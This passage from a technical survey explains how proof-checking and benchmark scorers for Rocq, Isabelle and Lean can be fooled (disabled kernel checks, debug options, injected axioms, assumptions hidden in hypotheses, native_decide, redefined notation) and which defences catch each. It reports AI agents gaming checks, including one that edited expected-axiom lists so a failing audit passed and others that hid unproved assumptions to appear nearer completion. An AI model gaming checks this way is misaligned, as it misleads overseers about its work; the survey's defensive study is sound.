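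The scoring program can also misread the list. An ordinary axiom appears as a name followed by its type, but the entry above is a sentence. A program that extracts only names with types and compares them with a list of permitted axioms could skip the sentence and record a pass. It is safer to reject any line the program doesn't recognise and to treat a missing list as a failure. A Rocq file can also print its own text, including a copy of the message that there are no assumptions. Running `Print Assumptions` from a second file that loads the compiled candidate makes it easier to tell the real output from an imitation.

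The command still relies on the Rocq process that loaded the file. Rocq can load plugins, compiled code that adds new commands and tactics, and according to its manual, a faulty plugin could lead to incorrect compiled files. For this reason, Rocq has a separate program, `rocqchk`, that rechecks compiled files and the libraries they depend on. It doesn't run the plugins, so they can't interfere with it. It can also detect a forged compiled library. However, it shares much of its code with Rocq's kernel, so a kernel bug could affect both.

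`rocqchk` returns a normal exit code if it finds no error and a positive one otherwise. But a normal code probably doesn't show that the guard, positivity and universe checks took place. The checker's source code contains a function that applies whatever settings it receives for these checks. If those are the settings stored with each definition, as seems likely, `rocqchk` will skip the checks that the compiler skipped. A scoring program should therefore run `rocqchk` with the option `-o`, which prints a summary of the assumptions at the end, and compare that summary with a list of permitted assumptions.

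Two other options reduce what `rocqchk` covers. `-norec` checks a file without its dependencies, and `-admit` accepts a library without checking it, usually because an earlier run already checked it. According to the manual, someone could replace the library between the two runs. `rocqchk` also ignores notation, so it can't check whether a symbol in a theorem has its usual meaning.

### Oracles in Isabelle

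An Isabelle theorem is a value of a protected data type in the programming language ML. Only the kernel's functions can create such values, and each function carries out one permitted step of reasoning. Isabelle doesn't normally store a complete proof for another program to check.

An oracle, a deliberate exception to this rule, is ML code whose results the kernel accepts as theorems without derivation. Oracles let Isabelle use outside tools, such as model checkers and decision procedures, without reconstructing their reasoning. The user has to decide whether to trust the tool and the code that translates between it and Isabelle.

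Isabelle's placeholder, named `sorry` like Lean's, also works through an oracle. It is always available in the interactive editor, but when Isabelle builds a project from the command line, `sorry` causes an error unless the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. An author can turn that option on in the project's configuration or in the theory file itself, so a scoring program can rely on the build to reject unfinished proofs only if it controls this option. A related setting, `skip_proofs`, makes Isabelle skip every proof as if the author had written `sorry`, which saves time when someone only wants to load the statements.

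Isabelle records the oracles used in each theorem's derivation, including those inherited from earlier theorems, and the command `thm_oracles` lists them. If any part of the derivation relies on `sorry`, the list includes an oracle called `skip_proof`, whichever of the two options allowed it. As in Rocq, the list therefore reveals that the check was relaxed. It doesn't include axioms, which a theory file can introduce with the command `axiomatization`, so a scoring program has to look for them separately. Searching the text for forbidden words is weak protection against either `sorry` or added axioms, because a theory file can contain ML code that runs while Isabelle processes it.

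### Debug options in Lean

Lean has no equivalent of `Unset Guard Checking` because its kernel has no separate termination check to turn off. The elaborator translates recursive functions into a more basic form before they reach the kernel. But a file can turn off the kernel's checking altogether with one line that sets the option `debug.skipKernelTC`. Lean then adds theorems to its environment without having the kernel check their proofs. The Lean Language Reference mentions this option as an example of code that clearly serves only to get around the system.

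Proving a false theorem with the option on also needs a faulty term, which could come from a buggy tactic or from a metaprogram that builds one deliberately. Lean's tactics usually build correct terms, and the elaborator still reports an error when a step doesn't fit the goal.

Take the faulty term ⟨hq, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩ for the simple theorem `test` at the start, which the kernel would normally reject. With `debug.skipKernelTC` on, Lean stores it as a proof of p ∧ q ∧ p. Someone who then runs `#print axioms` sees:

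```
'test' does not depend on any axioms
```

The report is correct, because the faulty term combines hp and hq without using an axiom. The command relies on the kernel having already checked the proof and doesn't check it again. A scoring program that checked only compilation and the axiom audit would pass the proof.

Replay catches the faulty proof because the option affects only the run of Lean that compiles the file. The compiled file contains the statement and the proof term, and lean4checker passes both to a kernel that checks them as usual and reports the error. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) relies on Comparator's replay to catch such proofs.

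Rocq and Lean therefore need different precautions. Rocq's assumption listing shows that a check was disabled, but rechecking the compiled file may skip the same check. In Lean, the listing can miss a disabled check, and rechecking the compiled file finds it.

Lean's other debug options are easier to detect. `debug.byAsSorry` replaces tactic proofs with `sorry`, and `debug.proofAsSorry` does the same to the proofs of theorems. Both save time when someone is investigating a problem elsewhere in a file. The resulting theorems depend on `sorryAx`, which `#print axioms` lists. Replay alone does not expose them, because the kernel accepts `sorryAx` like any other axiom, so a scorer for Lean needs to check axioms as well as replay proofs.

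| Option | Check disabled | Does the assumption listing show it? | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq: `Unset Guard Checking`, `bypass_check(guard)` | termination of recursive functions | yes, as "assumed to be guarded" | `Print Assumptions` |
| Rocq: `Unset Positivity Checking`, `bypass_check(positivity)` | positivity of inductive types; the flag also covers coinductive types | yes | `Print Assumptions` |
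| Rocq: `Unset Universe Checking`, `bypass_check(universes)`, `-type-in-type` | universe levels | yes | `Print Assumptions` |
| Isabelle: `quick_and_dirty` | the ban on `sorry` in command-line builds | yes, as an oracle | `thm_oracles`, or a build with the option off |
| Isabelle: `skip_proofs` | all proofs | yes, as an oracle | `thm_oracles`, or a build with the option off |
| Lean: `debug.skipKernelTC` | the kernel's check of each proof | no | replay |
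| Lean: `debug.byAsSorry`, `debug.proofAsSorry` | the proofs that `sorry` replaces | yes, as `sorryAx` | `#print axioms` |

### An anti-cheating system for proving agents

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, September 2026) presents a checking system for agents that write Rocq proofs. In the experiment, Claude Fable 5 proposed changes, including new tools, to the interface through which a language model uses Rocq. It proposed them one at a time, and two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, tried to prove theorems with each change. The rule for most changes was to keep them if the smaller models solved more problems with them. This process would have favoured any tool that made a gap in the checking easier to exploit, so a gap could have done lasting damage.

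Viennot and colleagues report that agents sometimes try to cheat the test program even when a proof assistant checks their work, though they don't give a count. For a single theorem, their system first checks that the agent hasn't changed the beginning of the file, including the imports and the statement. It then searches the agent's text for axioms, unfinished proofs and further imports. Its banned words include `Axiom`, `Parameter`, `admit`, `Admitted` and `Abort`, and it bans further imports because a library can hide a redefinition. Next, it recompiles the file alone in a clean directory. Finally, it runs `Print Assumptions` on the theorem and compares the result with a list of axioms from Rocq's standard library.

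The published list of banned words doesn't include the commands or attributes that turn off Rocq's three checks, but it ends with an ellipsis, so the list in the code may be longer. The assumption audit should make up for this, because `Print Assumptions` would list any unchecked function, such as f, that a proof depended on, and that entry wouldn't match any standard axiom. The result depends on whether the program rejects lines it can't parse, which the paper doesn't discuss.

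Banning words is also a weaker defence than the audit because Rocq files can introduce new syntax as they run. Rocq's *Basic notions and conventions* advises people who write tools to leave the parsing to Rocq. A text search can reject many simple attempts with little effort, but it isn't guaranteed to find every command. It can also reject a harmless file that contains a banned word only in a comment.

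When the test program recompiles the file, it chooses its own options, so any that an agent might have used in its own session, such as `-vos`, no longer apply. A clean directory isn't quite enough, however, because Rocq can silently load a startup script from the user's home directory before any file it compiles. An agent with general access to the computer could edit that script to change the notation in the theorem without touching the file. Compiling under a separate user account prevents this, as does Rocq's `-q` option, which ignores the script.

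Viennot and colleagues don't mention `rocqchk`, which would probably add little for short exercises, where the agent supplies only the proof of a fixed statement and can't import anything. It would be more useful for their five larger projects, in which the agents wrote four to six files each, with their own definitions. There, the system rebuilds everything in an isolated directory, compiles a set of tests against it and audits the assumptions of each test. The audit lists an unchecked definition if any test depends on it, but not if the definition supports only a lemma that the tests never use.

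The strict rules could also make the system reject valid proofs, because some of Rocq's automatic tactics for arithmetic, such as `lia` and `nra`, need an additional import. The remedy was to load these tactics in advance without relaxing the rules. Viennot and colleagues tested this change on 244 competition problems with two attempts at each. It turned 99 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures, the largest gain from any single change in the experiment. Wrongly rejected proofs may not account for all 99, since having the tactics loaded may also have led the models to use them more often.

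The system also doesn't rely on what the tools report. One tool, `auto_close`, tries a series of automatic tactics on a goal. For a time, it reported some goals as closed when a tactic had made no progress. The final compilation would have rejected any incomplete proof, so the bug could mislead the model but should not have raised its score. Claude Fable 5 wrote the anti-cheating system's code from a design by Viennot and colleagues, who reviewed its decisions every day. They also kept the tools for opening, building and verifying whole projects out of the selection process, partly to avoid rewarding ways to cheat.

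GPT-5.6 Terra solved 88% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F's Rocq version with the finished tools, 80% with an established set of tools, and 54% with only the compiler. The same anti-cheating rules applied to all three setups, so any remaining loophole in the rules would distort the comparison only if one setup made it easier to find.

Viennot and colleagues also moved their tools to Lean and tried them with Sonnet on 60 problems from PutnamBench, but they don't describe how they audited the Lean proofs. A direct translation of the Rocq system would miss a proof that sets `debug.skipKernelTC`. Recompiling the proof would run the line that sets the option again, `#print axioms` would not reveal it, and a list of banned words that covered only axioms and placeholders would let it through. The Lean version would also need to replay the compiled proof.

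## Axioms added by proving agents

An agent that can't finish a proof doesn't have to switch off any checks. It can give the kernel something extra to assume, as in this two-line Lean file:

```
axiom two_eq_five : 2 = 5
theorem wrong : 2 = 5 := two_eq_five
```

Lean accepts both lines without a warning. Since it can also prove that 2 and 5 are different, it could then prove any statement in the same file, including both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation.

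An agent can assume the theorem it had to prove, or the one lemma it couldn't prove, so it has little reason to add a more conspicuous axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in Lean benchmarks, calls this axiom injection. The assumed statement may well be true, in which case nobody will discover the problem by deriving a contradiction from it. But the proof is still worthless, because it assumes what it was supposed to establish.

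A scoring program that checks only for errors and placeholders will miss an added axiom. Vamshi and Yang took their scores from Kimina Lean Server, which runs many copies of Lean at once and returns whether each proof compiled, any error messages and any use of `sorry`. An added axiom need not affect any of these results. In a later audit, they looked specifically for `sorryAx`, so they could have missed an axiom with another name there too.

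### Banned words and dependency audits

The two common defences are banning words such as `axiom` and `sorry` from the source text and checking which axioms the finished theorem depends on.

*zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a scoring program that treated warnings as errors, banned 19 words, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, and ran `#print axioms`. Hatfield tried Gemini 3 Flash on 297 unsolved conjectures that Google DeepMind had collected in formal form. One proof passed, after 178 seconds, and was supposed to solve Green's Problem 24. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the formal statement was only a simple upper bound, already known in the literature but wrongly labelled as open, and Hatfield agreed to withdraw the claim. The word ban and axiom audit could not have caught this mistake, because the proof itself was correct.

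Other Lean users objected to the name "zero-trust". Adomas Baliuka said that Lean code could appear to prove a theorem in ways these checks would miss. He knew of no language model that had used such tricks to cheat on benchmarks, but thought reinforcement learning might produce one. Hatfield conceded that his checks suited output from a model that wasn't trying to get around them, and that they didn't cover redefined concepts or altered statements.

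A word ban is still useful for that kind of output. It takes almost no time, so it can reject an unfinished proof before Lean spends minutes compiling it, and it can show the agent which word to remove. It can also cover commands that leave no axiom behind, such as the Lean option that turns off the kernel's checking. However, it adds little protection against the three banned words that Hatfield named, because each makes the theorem depend on an extra axiom that the audit would find anyway (the one from `native_decide` records trust in compiled code).

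*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a system that translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean theorems, which agents then prove. An audit rejects any proof that depends on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. This rule excludes `sorry`, `admit`, `native_decide` and the binary arithmetic tactic `bv_decide` anywhere in the theorem's dependencies. An agent that judges a theorem to be false can return it with a reason instead of trying to force a proof.

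The audit is preferable to the ban mainly because a metaprogram can add an axiom directly to Lean's environment without the banned command appearing in the source text. The audit finds any axiom that the theorem depends on, however it was added.

*FormalQualBench* (2026), a benchmark released in March, consists of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Each problem is a small Lean file with the necessary definitions and one main theorem, whose proof is a `sorry`. The agent writes its proof in a second file, and Comparator compares the two. The permitted axioms in *FormalQualBench* are in a separate configuration file:

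```
"permitted_axioms": ["propext","Quot.sound","Classical.choice"]
```

The scoring program rejects every axiom outside the list, so nobody has to predict the name of an added axiom or the code that might create it.

The audit also has to run where the agent can't interfere with it. A Lean file can change how Lean processes later commands, so a `#print axioms` line at the end of the agent's own file is not fully reliable. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, agents have general access to a computer with Lean installed and could alter the library or the file containing the statement. The benchmark therefore takes only their source text from that computer and compiles it with a clean copy of Lean in a separate container. SafeVerify then checks the statement, replays the proof and compares its axioms with the standard three.

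### The MIP* = RE project

Benchmarks can fix the statement and the permitted axioms in advance. This is harder in a long project where agents write the proofs, the definitions, the intermediate statements and parts of the checking system. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) documented such a project in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*.

MIP* = RE is a theorem about a referee who questions two provers that share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. According to the theorem, this questioning can settle every problem whose "yes" answers a computer could confirm by an unlimited search. The proof depends on a test of whether the provers' answers come from a polynomial of low degree in each variable. The original proof was affected by a gap in the analysis of an earlier version of this test, so the replacement test was a natural target for formalization.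 AI agents wrote all the Lean code and completed the proof in 63 days. After further work in June, the library had 126,367 lines. People set the goals, resolved discrepancies with the published paper and audited the final theorem.

The team introduced five checks as problems appeared. Several refer to the project's blueprint, a document that links each claim in the paper to its counterpart in Lean.

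| Check | Introduced in 2026 | What it looks for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom audit | 15 April | axioms beyond those expected for a theorem | the build fails |
| Hypothesis scanner | 26 April | a hypothesis that closely resembles the theorem's conclusion | a report at first; blocks merging from 11 May |
| Review of helper structures | 9 May | bundles of assumptions that nothing constructs or uses | maintainers block merging unless an open task records what is missing |
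| Name scanner | 11 May | words such as `Bridge`, `Package` and `Assumptions` in theorems linked to the paper | blocks merging from the same day |
| Blueprint audit | 20 May | results marked complete despite warning words in their names or comments | a report for review |

Reviewers also compared the mathematics with the paper. A separate script banned `axiom` commands in the source text, but the team relied on the audit, which ran during every build, to verify the finished proof. By the end, the audit included 68 assertions that a result used only the standard axioms and 228 that a result did not depend on an unfinished proof.

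On 20 May, a theorem called `selfImprovement` temporarily depended on a lemma that still contained `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and the axiom audit failed. An agent in an automated repair session added the placeholder to two lists of expected axioms so that the check would pass. An audit detected the change fourteen minutes later, and the next repair restored both lists and proved the lemma. The work was merged later that day with the strict check in place, and the relaxed lists never reached the main version of the project. Lu and colleagues found no other case of an agent relaxing these lists.

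The agent's task was to repair a failing build, and editing the lists was a quick way to do it. After the edit, the theorem still depended on `sorryAx`, and running `#print axioms` on it would have shown this, but a person or program that relied on the audit would have seen a pass.

The automated reviewer already loaded its instructions from the project's main version, so an agent couldn't weaken the criteria for its own work. But the expected axioms were evidently in a file that the agent could edit and test together with its proof. Loading that file from the main version too would have kept the edit from affecting the check, even if nobody noticed it.

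Recent benchmarks separate the two more strictly. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives each agent a disposable copy of a workspace where it can read the trusted statements and the list of permitted axioms. Only the agent's proof file and an optional folder of lemmas count towards the result. The workspaces come from *Lean Eval*, a benchmark that counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution.

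### Assumptions moved into hypotheses

Even an audit that no agent can edit has a blind spot. The first example in this section declared 2 = 5 as an axiom. The same assumption can appear as a hypothesis of the theorem instead:

```
theorem wrong_again (h : 2 = 5) : 2 = 5 := h
#print axioms wrong_again
```

Lean prints:

```
'wrong_again' does not depend on any axioms
```

The report is correct. The theorem is only that if 2 = 5, then 2 = 5, which is true. The error is to take it for a proof of 2 = 5, or to mark it in a project as the finished version of a result that had no such hypothesis.

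The MIP* = RE project temporarily used an assumption of this kind. In April, an automated issue tracker flagged a theorem that depended on an unproved result about the classical version of the test. The team withdrew the change, made the unproved result an explicit hypothesis and added the axiom audit. The team was open about the hypothesis, and the finished main theorem does not include it. But the audit would not have detected it if it had been left in.

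Agents also made such changes when a proof was difficult. The theorem `selfImprovement` was supposed to construct a quantum measurement with certain properties. An early version instead assumed that such a measurement existed, bundled into a structure called `SelfImprovementBridgePackage`. Nobody filed an issue about that bundle for 31 days.

Such assumptions made the project look closer to completion than it was. On 29 April, only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, but 114 of the 283 results in the blueprint were not yet fully formalized. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to a peak of ten. This was an improvement because the axiom audit can detect an assumption once it is a `sorry` again. The last placeholder disappeared on 23 May.

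Automatic scanners can find some of these hypotheses. On 18 April, an agent added a hypothesis to another theorem that contained all 11 distinctive terms in the theorem's conclusion. The hypothesis scanner flags this version when run on the old files, although reviewers had found the problem before the scanner existed. A hypothesis that made the same claim in different terms would be harder for the scanner to detect.

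The name scanner is essentially another word ban, so someone can satisfy it by renaming things. When Lu and colleagues ran its final version on earlier snapshots, it flagged 63 results on 6 May and none from 11 May, the day it began to block merging. But the proofs were not finished by then, since agents proved an important lemma behind `selfImprovement` only later.

Keeping the theorem statement fixed is a much stronger defence. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, the statement must match the one the system generated byte for byte, so an agent can't add a hypothesis to it. The agent can still write helper lemmas with any hypotheses, but these are harmless because the main theorem's proof must establish a lemma's hypotheses to use it.

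The MIP* = RE project started without a trusted formal statement, so one of the original paper's authors and the project team read the final theorem and all the definitions it used, down to Lean's basic concepts. They read the definitions because an assumption can also be hidden there. In July, the team exported the theorem and its definitions into a single file and used Comparator to confirm that the library proved exactly that statement.

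The final theorem differs from the published one in its hypotheses. The paper requires a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d is the maximum degree in each. The formal version requires k to be positive and at least 400md, a bound that a later step of the proof needs.

The second condition matters when d = 0. The paper's version then allows k = 0, and its error formula gives exactly 0 because it contains the factor k². Suppose the provers answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. If the test is allowed to fail with probability 1, this strategy satisfies all the paper's hypotheses, but no polynomial of degree 0 matches both answers, because such polynomials are constant. The published statement is false in this case, and the extra hypothesis corrects it. A rule against all added hypotheses would have ruled out this correction, so the team left such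 decisions to people, who reviewed 25 recorded discrepancies between the paper and the formal proof.

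## Proofs by compiled evaluation in Lean

Lean's `native_decide` tactic proves a claim by running compiled code, and whenever it does, it adds an axiom outside Lean's standard three. A scorer that permits only the standard axioms will reject such a proof, even if the claim is true and the agent added no assumption of its own to avoid a difficult proof.

### One claim, three ways to compute it

The square of a whole number below 10 never leaves remainder 2 on division by 4. Anyone can confirm this by trying ten numbers, and Lean has three tactics that do the same:

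```
example : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2 := by decide
example : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2 := by decide +kernel
example : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2 := by native_decide
```

`decide`, `decide +kernel` and `native_decide` all use a decision procedure, a function from Lean's library that tries the numbers and returns either a proof of the claim or a refutation. With `decide`, the elaborator evaluates the function step by step from its definition, and the kernel repeats the computation when it checks the proof. `decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's evaluation. With `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, Lean compiles the function, runs the compiled code and records the answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the computation.

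| Tactic | What performs the computation | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | the elaborator, then the kernel | the kernel |
| `decide +kernel` | the kernel | the kernel |
| `native_decide` | compiled code | the kernel, the compiler, the runtime and any replacement code |

Avoiding `native_decide` keeps the compiler's handling of the user's own functions out of the trusted base. It doesn't protect a proof from every runtime bug, because the kernel is itself a compiled program.

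### When compiled code and definition disagree

The replacement code in the last row exists for speed. The attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` let an author have the compiler use different code in place of a function's definition. The kernel still uses the definition, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the two are equivalent.

Suppose a function's definition returns 0 for every input, but its replacement returns 1 for the input 5. The kernel can prove from the definition that the result for 5 is 0, while `native_decide` can run the replacement and prove that the result is 1. Together the two theorems give 0 = 1. A compiler bug that changed the result would have the same effect. In the Lean forum discussion *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) said that compiled evaluation effectively turns every `implemented_by` into an axiom.

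Some of these agreements rest on testing. Until recently, Lean's floating-point numbers had no logical definition, so the kernel could not compute a result that contradicted the processor's. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) describes a new mathematical model of these numbers. The developers compared the model with the native implementation on cases from a standard test suite. If the two differed on a case outside the suite, `native_decide` could probably prove a contradiction.

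In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Rute (2025) asked Lean users for known mismatches, and they found one that needed neither a new axiom nor a new replacement. Rute thought faulty replacements were the most likely problem in practice, but said developers fixed each one as soon as someone found it. Cameron Zwarich, who was working on the compiler, wanted to prioritize bugs that people were likely to encounter when using reinforcement learning with Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

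### The changing entry in the axiom list

Lean's axiom list once did not show whether a proof used compiled evaluation. In October 2023, Carneiro used a function that read a random byte, so it could return different answers on different runs. With some luck, he obtained a proof of `False` for which `#print axioms` reported no axioms. The developers responded by adding a marker axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, that every compiled evaluation would depend on. The axiom first asserted `False`, but they soon changed it to a true statement.

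In February 2026 Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different design. Previously, the kernel called the compiled code when it checked the proof. Since Lean 4.29.0, the tactic runs the code first and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom for that particular computation. Breitner gave this example of the change for `bv_decide`, which also uses compiled evaluation:

```
Before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
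After:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The new entry names the theorem and the tactic, and a user can click on it to jump to the line that added it. But a scoring program that searches only for `Lean.trustCompiler` will now miss the dependence. That search was already not fully reliable, because an earlier bug could leave the name out of the list. A program that rejects any axiom except the three standard ones needs no change.

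### The rank of 3×3 matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two 3×3 matrices takes 27 multiplications of entries. In 1976 Laderman published a method that takes 23, and nobody knew whether 22 would be enough. *The Rank of 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂ Is 23* (Tomar, October 2026) proves that 23 is the minimum over F₂, the number system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. This minimum is called the rank. The same bound holds for methods with integer coefficients, but over the rational numbers the rank could still be anything from 19 to 23. Tomar used AI tools to find the proof and to write the programs and the Lean code.

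The proof is a search for a method with 22 multiplications. Each time, the method multiplies a sum of entries from the first matrix by a sum of entries from the second. Tomar's programs list the possible sets of 22 sums for the first matrix, counting sets that differ only by a symmetry as one. Mathematical arguments excluded most of these sets, leaving 75,327,600, and a further search showed that none of the remaining sets could be completed to a working method.

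Lean checks the searches using certificates, which are records the search programs write as they run. For each kind of certificate, Tomar wrote a checker in Lean and proved from the three standard axioms that whatever the checker accepts is true. Nobody therefore has to trust the search programs, but the checkers still have to be run on about 13 terabytes of certificates.

Tomar used `native_decide` for the largest checks because compiled code ran them 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. This version of the proof took about 478,000 vCPU-hours to compute, or 55 years on a single virtual processor. Each of its 4,381,024 certificate batches and 23 further evaluations added an axiom, so `#print axioms` lists 4,381,047 axioms in addition to the standard three.

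#### A proof of False from an outdated library

Tomar found one weakness that exists even when the compiler is correct. Lean finds a compiled checker by its name and doesn't verify that the compiled library came from the checker's current definition. If an author fixes a checker that accepted bad data but forgets to rebuild the library, `native_decide` runs the old code and records its answer as a fact about the new definition. Tomar tried this with a toy checker and an outdated library, and Lean accepted a proof of `False`.

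For the real computation, Tomar therefore put each library in a directory named after the library's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. Every batch records the hashes of the code it used, and the script that combines the batches rejects any batch whose hashes don't match the final build.

Tomar also selected 744 batches to recheck with Lean's interpreter, which doesn't use the compiled library or the C compiler. The interpreter was 45 to 200 times slower, so Tomar reran only 382 of the batches, mostly the smaller ones, and all gave identical results. This is good evidence that the compiled library wasn't outdated, but weaker evidence that Lean's compiler made no error, because the interpreter runs code that the same compiler produced.

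#### The kernel-only proof

Tomar then produced another proof, in which the kernel performs every check. Its final theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, and the build took about 530,000 vCPU-hours.

That is only 11% more than the compiled version, despite the stated speed advantage, because the kernel-only proof doesn't repeat the same work. The compiled version included an enumeration with 740 billion steps, which was too large for the kernel. Tomar replaced it with a short mathematical argument and two enumerations totaling about 74 billion steps. If compiled checks took up most of the original 478,000 hours, repeating them unchanged in the kernel would have taken tens of millions of hours.

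The proof is still not easy for someone else to check, even with the shorter axiom list. It consists of 14.2 million Lean modules, and Tomar deleted the certificates inside them after the build, so anyone replaying the proof independently would have to generate them again. Tomar tried to replay a random sample of 9,165 modules from the enumerations. Lean's checker accepted 5,912 and rejected none, but the other 3,253 could not be replayed because they needed modules that no longer existed.

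### A card game and a conjecture about powerful numbers

Two smaller projects from 2026 made opposite choices about compiled evaluation. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) used Lean to analyse Pokémon card tournaments. They calculated a Nash equilibrium from the win rates of 14 kinds of deck against one another. This equilibrium is a mix of decks that no single deck can beat on average, and it does not include the most popular deck, Dragapult. Of the project's 2,627 theorems, 145 rely on `native_decide`, including the main results about the equilibrium.

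Ramos and Soria tried the ordinary `decide`, but the kernel could not efficiently evaluate `Fin.foldl`, a library function that their matrix calculations use as a loop. They thought a version that worked in the kernel was possible but would take a lot of work. Lean 4.33.0 has since changed `Fin.foldl` so that the kernel can evaluate it, removing the obstacle they named. The full calculation might still be too slow.

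The paper's abstract discloses that its proofs depend on the compiler. Elsewhere the paper claims a "zero-axiom" standard, which is accurate only for axioms that someone declares by hand. It also says that nobody has reported a compiler bug that would invalidate its proofs. That may be true of the rational arithmetic it discusses, but Rute's discussion had already collected other ways to prove `False` with `native_decide`.

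Sampling error in the win rates is probably a bigger weakness in their argument than the compiler, however. They recalculated the equilibrium 10,000 times with win rates drawn from the range of sampling error. Dragapult stayed out of the mix in 77.9% of the runs, but exactly the same set of decks appeared in only 2.1%. Checking the arithmetic in the kernel would not reduce this uncertainty. Lean still helped them find mistakes. Of the 14 errors it caught during development, 11 were win rates that they had copied incorrectly.

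Mian and Siddique (2026) banned `native_decide` in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴*. The conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime in its factorization appears at least twice, as in 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². Uncertified searches had already found no counterexample below 10²², so a search up to only 10¹⁴ was worth doing only if readers could trust it more, and compiled evaluation would have weakened that trust.

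They first reduced the problem by hand. An even number that isn't divisible by 4 can't be powerful, because 2 divides it only once. Of two even numbers that differ by 2, one is not divisible by 4, so three consecutive powerful numbers would have to start with an odd number. It is enough, then, to find all pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2 and show that the number between each pair isn't powerful. Only seven such pairs exist below 10¹⁴. The first is 25 and 27, and 26 isn't powerful because 2 divides it only once.

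Finding the pairs took the most computation. A single kernel computation up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but the same computation up to 10⁹ ran out of usable memory. Mian and Siddique therefore proved once that their checker finds every pair in an interval, and ran it on one interval at a time, each in a separate process. They also had to write their own square root function, because the kernel can't evaluate the library's version in such a proof. Sharing a table of numbers that each interval check would otherwise recompute made the checks up to 10¹² about 24 times faster. Together, the theorems for 10¹² and 10¹⁴ needed 3,524 interval checks and about 46 CPU-hours.

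### Trusted tactics and untrusted proofs

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes `native_decide`, a general tool, from specific tactics that use compiled evaluation internally. It describes tactics such as `bv_decide` as "generally trustworthy". `bv_decide` proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers using an outside solver. The solver returns a certificate that compiled Lean code checks, so a user has to trust the checker but not the solver. The checker is the same for everyone, and the developers have vetted it. With `native_decide`, the author of a proof chooses which function to run, and a faulty replacement in any imported library could affect the result.

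Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, said that the dependence then shown in the axiom list amounted to trust in "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", and that the entry was useful mainly for confirming that nobody had used compiled evaluation. The newer axioms partly address this objection by showing which tactic ran and the result it reported, but they still don't list the replacements that the compiled code used.

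A scorer of untrusted proofs can't accept an axiom just because its name suggests that it came from `bv_decide`, since a metaprogram could add an axiom with such a name. Replaying the proof with lean4checker or Comparator doesn't help, because they have no access to the compiler and can't repeat the computation. To accept these proofs safely, a scorer would have to examine each axiom's statement and rerun the computation with code it trusts. Rejecting them all is much simpler, and during training it is usually worse to reward a false theorem than to leave a true one unrewarded.

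This strictness can exclude correct proofs, as Tomar's work shows. A scorer that allows only the three standard axioms would reject the compiled proof and accept the kernel-only proof of the same theorem. Someone who had stopped after the compiled version would have received no credit for a correct result. The same scorer would reject 5.5% of Ramos and Soria's theorems, including the ones the paper is about. The restriction also makes programs harder to verify, since their proofs often need facts about 32-bit or 64-bit numbers that `bv_decide` can prove automatically. An agent that may not use it has to find another proof or give up.

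None of these projects measured how many true theorems such a rule excludes in general. The number should fall as the kernel becomes able to evaluate more functions, as it did with `Fin.foldl`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0-rc1 (2026-02-17)* (2026) also introduces `decide_cbv`, a tactic that evaluates a decision procedure by simplifying it step by step. Users can register proved theorems for the tactic to use when evaluating particular functions, so a faster method no longer has to be an unproved replacement.

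## Comparator and the checking of FrontierMath Erdős submissions

A proof that depends only on Lean's three standard axioms doesn't rely on Lean's compiler, so a separate program can recheck it, as both lean4checker and Comparator do. The Lean Language Reference lists four checks in order of strictness.

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, whatever bugs the tactics have | Imported libraries contain no unfinished proofs or unsound axioms |
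| `#print axioms` | Finds placeholders and added axioms anywhere in the dependencies | The authors of the libraries are honest |
| lean4checker | Finds theorems that never properly reached the kernel | The compiled files are well formed, and nobody has changed what the statement means or tampered with the computer |
| Comparator | Protects the statement and the computer from a malicious proof | The trusted statement, the sandbox, the kernel and Comparator itself |

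The manual describes the editor marks as sufficient for everyday work. It recommends running lean4checker routinely on whole projects, partly because Lean can mishandle a proof on its way to the kernel, for example when processing several proofs in parallel.

lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the compiled files it reads, so an attacker could craft a file with invalid memory addresses. It also runs after the build, and building a malicious file may already have compromised the computer.

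lean4checker also doesn't check whether the theorem proved is the one the user wanted. A few days after Lean users found DeepSeek's false proofs, Rute (2025) described in *A better Lean checker* a file that redefines + on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 is 0. It passes `lake build`, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and Lean's commands for displaying a theorem still show `1 + 0 = 0`.

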